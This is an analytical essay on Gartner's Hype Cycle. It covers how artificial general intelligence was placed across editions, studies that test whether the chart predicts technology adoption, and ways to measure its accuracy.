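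The 2017 and 2018 editions had also placed AGI in the Innovation Trigger, with more than 10 years to plateau. The 2025 edition gave the same estimate, counted from 2025.

| Edition | Time to plateau | Plateau no earlier than |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | More than 10 years | Summer 2027 |
| 2018 | More than 10 years | Summer 2028 |
| 2025 | More than 10 years | Summer 2035 |

The earliest date allowed by the symbol therefore moved eight years later over eight years. An analyst who had always expected AGI to reach the plateau in 2040 would have chosen "more than 10 years" every time, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that Gartner became more pessimistic. The category has no upper limit, so an estimate can be wrong only if AGI becomes mainstream within 10 years. Even the 2017 estimate is still untested because its 10 years have not passed.

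The estimate also refers to adoption rather than invention. If a laboratory built AGI in 2030 and it took six years to spread to 30 per cent of its target audience, the 2025 symbol would still be correct. The symbol therefore does not mean that Gartner expects nobody to build AGI before 2035.

BigDATAwire reports that AGI "slid backward on the curve" between 2024 and 2025. Technologies only move forward in Gartner's model, so its analysts must have revised their view of AGI. Because hype largely determines positions that early on the curve, the move suggests they saw less excitement about AGI than before, or thought they had placed it too far along in 2024. The move does not measure technical progress.

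In 2025, Gartner placed AGI under the theme of hypermachinity, its word for the philosophy behind building ever more autonomous and intelligent systems. Gartner says these systems outperform traditional processes "in speed, accuracy and consistency". The theme also included humanoid robots, intelligent simulation and domain-specific generative AI. It therefore grouped AGI, which did not exist, with some technologies that companies could already buy.

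Gartner said that the technologies on the 2025 edition had the potential to deliver transformational benefits "within the next two to 10 years", yet it placed AGI more than 10 years from the plateau. But a technology may bring large benefits to its first users long before it reaches the plateau. If AGI arrived in 2031 and transformed a few industries by 2034, both the statement and AGI's placement could be right.

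But Gartner has not kept the two ideas separate. In its 2023 forecast for generative AI, Gartner treated the symbol's two to five years as the time to "transformational benefit". On that reading, the symbol for AGI means that its transformational benefit is more than 10 years away, outside the range of two to 10 years that Gartner gave for the whole chart. Machine customers had the same problem in 2024. The range is best read as a loose description of the chart, and the symbol as Gartner's estimate for a particular entry.

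## Tests of whether the chart predicts what happens

The Hype Cycle predicts that companies will eventually adopt a technology and that it will pass through a peak and a trough on the way. Each edition also predicts how long the technology will take to reach the plateau. Researchers have tested different parts of these predictions and found that anywhere from a handful of technologies to "most" of them behaved as predicted.

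### How many technologies complete the cycle

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, looked for a retrospective of the old charts in 2016 and found none, so he wrote one. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* compares the editions since 1995 with what later happened to the technologies on them.

More than 200 technologies had appeared on the chart at least once, more than 50 of them in only one edition. Mullany found only a handful, about 2 per cent, that Gartner had spotted early and that had then moved more or less as predicted from start to finish: cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink. Mullany also found that Gartner had missed most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 when they were starting to spread. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, concluded that the chart did not predict very well.

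Gartner's own analysts concede some of the omissions, and they train new colleagues using the smartphone as a cautionary example of a technology whose importance the firm overlooked. The smartphone is a kind of technology, so Gartner can't excuse this omission by saying that it doesn't track individual products.

Among the AI entries that Mullany picked out from the 1995 chart, speech recognition looked almost ready but took decades longer to mature, so the chart was wrong mainly about the timing. Mullany writes that another entry, emergent computing, "simply disappeared from public consciousness". But neural networks, which the term covered, later became AI's leading method, so the entry can count as a failure or a success depending on whether one tracks the term or the technology.

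The figure of 2 per cent is a harsh measure of the chart. Mullany used personal judgement rather than a fixed adoption threshold, and counted a technology as a success only if Gartner had identified it early and it had moved through the phases in order. An entry that Gartner removed after one edition could not meet the second requirement, however well it later sold. Many entries had also had too little time. Given the range of 10 to 30 years that Raskino gave The Irish Times, a technology first listed in 2010 would not be expected to complete the cycle by 2016. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the entries from the late 1990s.

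The Economist extended this work in August 2024 in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that "perhaps a fifth" went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Many others came into wide use without falling into the trough. It estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fell into it never rose again.

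If both estimates describe the same set of technologies, they also imply how many enter the trough at all. Four in ten of those that enter recover, and the ones that recover are a fifth of the total, so the share that enters is:

$$\frac{0.20}{0.40} = 0.50$$

About half of all technologies would then fall into the trough, and 30 per cent of the total would stay there. But "perhaps a fifth" is a rough estimate. If the figure were 15 per cent, 38 per cent of technologies would enter the trough, and if it were 25 per cent, 63 per cent would. In each case, more than a third of technologies would skip the phase that gives the curve its distinctive shape.

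The Economist's four in ten is easy to confuse with Raskino's 40 per cent. Raskino's figure is a share of all the technologies Gartner tracks, including any that might reach the plateau without a slump, while The Economist's is a share of those already in the trough.

Generative AI is less likely to fail than the six-in-ten estimate suggests, although Gartner put it in the trough of the AI chart in 2025. The estimate is an average over many kinds of technology, and generative AI's use was already far above the 5 per cent ceiling that Linden and Fenn give for the trough. Such wide use improves a technology's chance of survival, even if many of the projects built on it fail.

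### The study of 151 technologies

In *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Truong (2025) cites a 2020 study of 151 emerging technologies as showing that most of them go through all five stages before they are widely accepted. This would contradict both Mullany and The Economist.

The study that fits this description is *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen, 2020), but its summary reports quite different findings. The study used the charts to rank 151 technologies from the Hype Cycles of 2008 to 2017, then calculated six kinds of index from the ranks, including one comparing each technology's strength with that of the others and one for detecting weak signals. The summary reports a top ten but doesn't give the share of technologies that completed the curve.

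This ranking is far from a test of adoption, since a technology could evidently rank high without having reached the plateau in practice. In the top ten, augmented reality comes first, human augmentation second and quantum computing third. Speech recognition, in fourth place, had many users by 2017, but quantum computing had not reached mainstream business use.

Even if most of the 151 had moved through the phases in order, the evidence would be circular, because the positions are Gartner's own judgements and an analyst who believes in the curve will tend to move an entry along it as the years pass. Orderly movement therefore shows that Gartner applies its model consistently, but testing whether the technology did what the model predicted requires data on sales, adoption or use. The ten-year window is also a problem, because it is only as long as the shortest cycle in Raskino's range.

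These sources disagree much less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Mullany counted technologies that had both a good record on the chart and success outside it. The Economist tracked what happened to technologies over time. Kaivo-oja and colleagues ranked technologies using the charts themselves. Truong's sentence is weak evidence for the curve, since the study behind it seems to have measured something else.

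### Missing measurements and inconsistent placement

Academic critics have focused on how Gartner decides where to place technologies on the chart. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined the energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They checked three of these against outside data: tidal power, solar photovoltaics and integrated gasification combined cycle, a type of power station that turns coal or another fuel into gas before burning it. They used counts of news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure the public's interest.

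After comparing these data with Gartner's method, they wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach". They proposed a mathematical model that would let Gartner quantify its analysis. Outsiders would then have a rule to check a placement against.

Three energy technologies are a small sample, and the results may not carry over to software, which companies can try at much lower cost. News counts also measure attention rather than expectations, so a scandal could raise the count just as people stopped believing in a technology. The same objection applies to Gartner, which uses media citations as evidence. Gartner could answer much of the criticism by publishing a rule for interpreting them.

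In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found "incongruences" connected with Gartner's reports. Such a mismatch is more damaging than one with outside data, since a model should at least fit the records of the people who use it. They suggested that researchers still look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within existing models of how technologies develop and without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

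Gartner's placements are sometimes inconsistent. It moved artificial general intelligence backwards in 2025, and on the AI chart it moved edge AI (AI that runs on or near the device that uses it) and cloud AI services backwards between 2023 and 2024. At least one Gartner analyst has described a rule against moving any entry backwards, because doing so would amount to admitting an error. Correcting a bad position is better than leaving it, but anyone testing the chart then has to decide which position counts as the forecast. The first is the fair choice, because clients had to act on it before the correction.

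### Entries that vanish from the chart

A bigger choice is how to treat the entries that Gartner removes. Suppose that in a hypothetical study of 100 entries, 20 are now in mainstream use and 30 have clearly failed. The other 50 were dropped from the chart, and the researcher doesn't know what happened to them.

| Treatment of the 50 vanished entries | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 20 of 100 | 20% |
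| Count them as successes | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Leave them out | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Treat them as unknown | Between 20 and 70 of 100 | 20% to 70% |

Leaving the vanished entries out looks like a neutral compromise, but it contains an assumption. If *p* is the share of vanished entries that really succeeded, the true success rate is:

$$\frac{20 + 50p}{100}$$

This equals 40 per cent only when *p* is 0.4, which is the success rate among the entries with known outcomes. A researcher who drops the vanished entries therefore assumes that they succeeded at the same rate as the rest, and there is no good reason to believe that. Gartner removes some entries while they are thriving, as it did with deep neural nets in 2019, and others may vanish because suppliers and clients have lost interest.

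The success rate in the example could therefore be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent, which is too wide a range to judge the chart by. The researcher could narrow it by finding out what happened to the missing entries. If the researcher investigated 20 of them, chosen at random, and found 10 in mainstream use, the best estimate of *p* would be 0.5 and the overall success rate would be about 45 per cent. The researcher would need to decide beforehand how to treat a technology that survived under another name. Otherwise, the result the researcher hoped for could influence whether emergent computing was counted as a success or a failure.

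The result also depends on how success is defined. Suppose that only eight of the 20 known successes went through a peak and a trough in the right order. Using the same 100 entries, a critic who counts only those eight and treats every vanished entry as a failure gets 8 per cent, while a defender who considers only adoption and assumes that all the vanished entries succeeded gets 70 per cent.

Some entries in a real sample would also have no final result yet. With cycles of up to 30 years, a technology listed in 2016 might not have one until 2046. A researcher can handle this by comparing only entries of the same age, for example by measuring the share of all entries that reached mainstream use within 10 years of first appearing.

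### Tests on generative AI

Truong tested the curve directly on generative AI. To follow opinion over time, Truong scored a large set of tweets about generative AI applications for sentiment and emotion. The first hypothesis was that opinion would go through the stages of Gartner's curve. The second was that it would go through the stages of the Kübler-Ross change curve, a model of grief that managers have adapted to describe how employees react to change, from shock and denial through depression to acceptance.

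Truong presents the study as empirical validation of both models for generative AI, but it can't have validated the whole of Gartner's curve. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the study is from April 2025, so it covers less than two and a half years of widespread public use. Opinion could rise, fall and perhaps rise again in that time, but a recovery in sentiment on Twitter wouldn't show that the technology had reached the plateau. People who post about generative AI also poorly represent the companies that Gartner advises.

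The pattern may also be too easy to find. Truong allows that some technologies may complete the cycle in months or even weeks while others take years. If stages can be any length, almost any series of scores that rises, falls and rises again will fit. A stricter test would fix the required depth and timing of the fall in advance, and compare the curve with a simpler alternative, such as excitement that fades and stays low.

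Two projects from 2026 use simulations to study the question. *Modeling Hype*, a conference abstract, describes a model in which expectations respond to a technology's performance and media attention can amplify them. Adoption then affects how much suppliers reinvest, and so how fast the technology improves. In preliminary runs, expectations overshot, adoption slowed after disappointing performance, and both recovered as the technology improved. The depth and timing of the disappointment depended strongly on how responsive the media were, how slowly people adjusted their expectations and how quickly suppliers learned.

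The model shows that plausible causes can produce Gartner's curve, but not how often they do, and it had not yet been calibrated against industry evidence. Its sensitivity also suggests that one standard curve will fit different technologies badly. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Mirage of maturity* that social dynamics alone can generate the whole pattern, including the recovery. If so, expectations could rise after a slump because people are copying one another's optimism, and a company couldn't take the rise as proof that the technology now works.

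### Gartner's defence, and how to test it

Gartner presents the Hype Cycle mainly as a guide to timing, meant to help clients avoid adopting a technology too early, giving up on it too soon, adopting it too late or keeping it too long. Gartner also acknowledges that some technologies "fall off along the way". On this view, a technology that never reaches the plateau doesn't refute the chart, and a client who waited because of its warning may have saved a lot of money.

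The defence has some force, because a chart that persuaded executives to distrust excitement could be useful even if it forecast poorly. Gartner also varies its advice according to how much risk a client will accept. A bold company might adopt early, a moderate one would first want a sound analysis of costs and benefits, and a cautious one could wait until others had shown results. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the curve.

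But advice about timing depends on a forecast, because telling a client not to give up too soon helps only if the technology recovers. On The Economist's estimate, a client who stuck with every technology in the trough would be wrong six times out of 10. If the failures returned nothing, the four successes would have to return 2.5 times the money put into them for the client to break even. Some technologies return far more than that, so persistence could still be profitable, but the client would need to know roughly what the odds were.

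The general warning that "some fall off" is compatible with a failure rate of 5 per cent or 95 per cent. Gartner could also mark likely failures in advance with its "obsolete before plateau" symbol. So if an entry marked "two to five years" fails, that forecast should count as wrong despite the warning.

The Emerging Technologies chart usually drops its AI entries before they reach the trough. It can help a client avoid adopting a technology too early, but it is little help in avoiding giving up too soon or hanging on too long. For those decisions, a client needs Gartner's other charts or its analysts.

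Gartner has sometimes presented the Hype Cycle as more than a guide to timing. *A model for picking technology winners?*, a 2009 review of Jackie Fenn and Raskino's book on the Hype Cycle, says the book claims to offer managers a proven way to anticipate the future of innovation in their industry. Gartner still calls the chart an "objective map", but the legal notice on the same page says its publications consist of opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact". The notice more accurately describes how analysts place the entries.

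Gartner says Hype Cycles "reduce the risk of your technology investment decisions", the claim that matters most to clients, but it gives no figures to support this. Renewed subscriptions and satisfied customers wouldn't be enough evidence, since a company that avoided a failed technology might have avoided it without the chart. As a counterexample, one Gartner analyst has recalled clients who bought a technology early because of its expected movement on the chart, then couldn't deploy it when it languished.

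A randomised trial would provide much better evidence. Gartner could give 200 client companies its written profiles of the same 10 technologies, and also give half the companies, chosen at random, each technology's position on the chart and time to plateau. Each company would record whether it planned to invest, wait or stop. Five years later, researchers would compare the two groups' losses on abandoned projects and gains from technologies that worked. Because both groups had the profiles, any clear difference would come from the chart rather than the rest of Gartner's research.

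An easier test would use the old editions. Researchers would take every entry that Gartner marked "two to five years", including those that later disappeared from the chart, and calculate what share reached 30 per cent of a defined audience within five years. They would then compare the accuracy of Gartner's estimates with that of a crude rule, such as predicting that every new technology will take 10 years. If Gartner's estimates did no better than the rule, clients would have little reason to use them to time investments.
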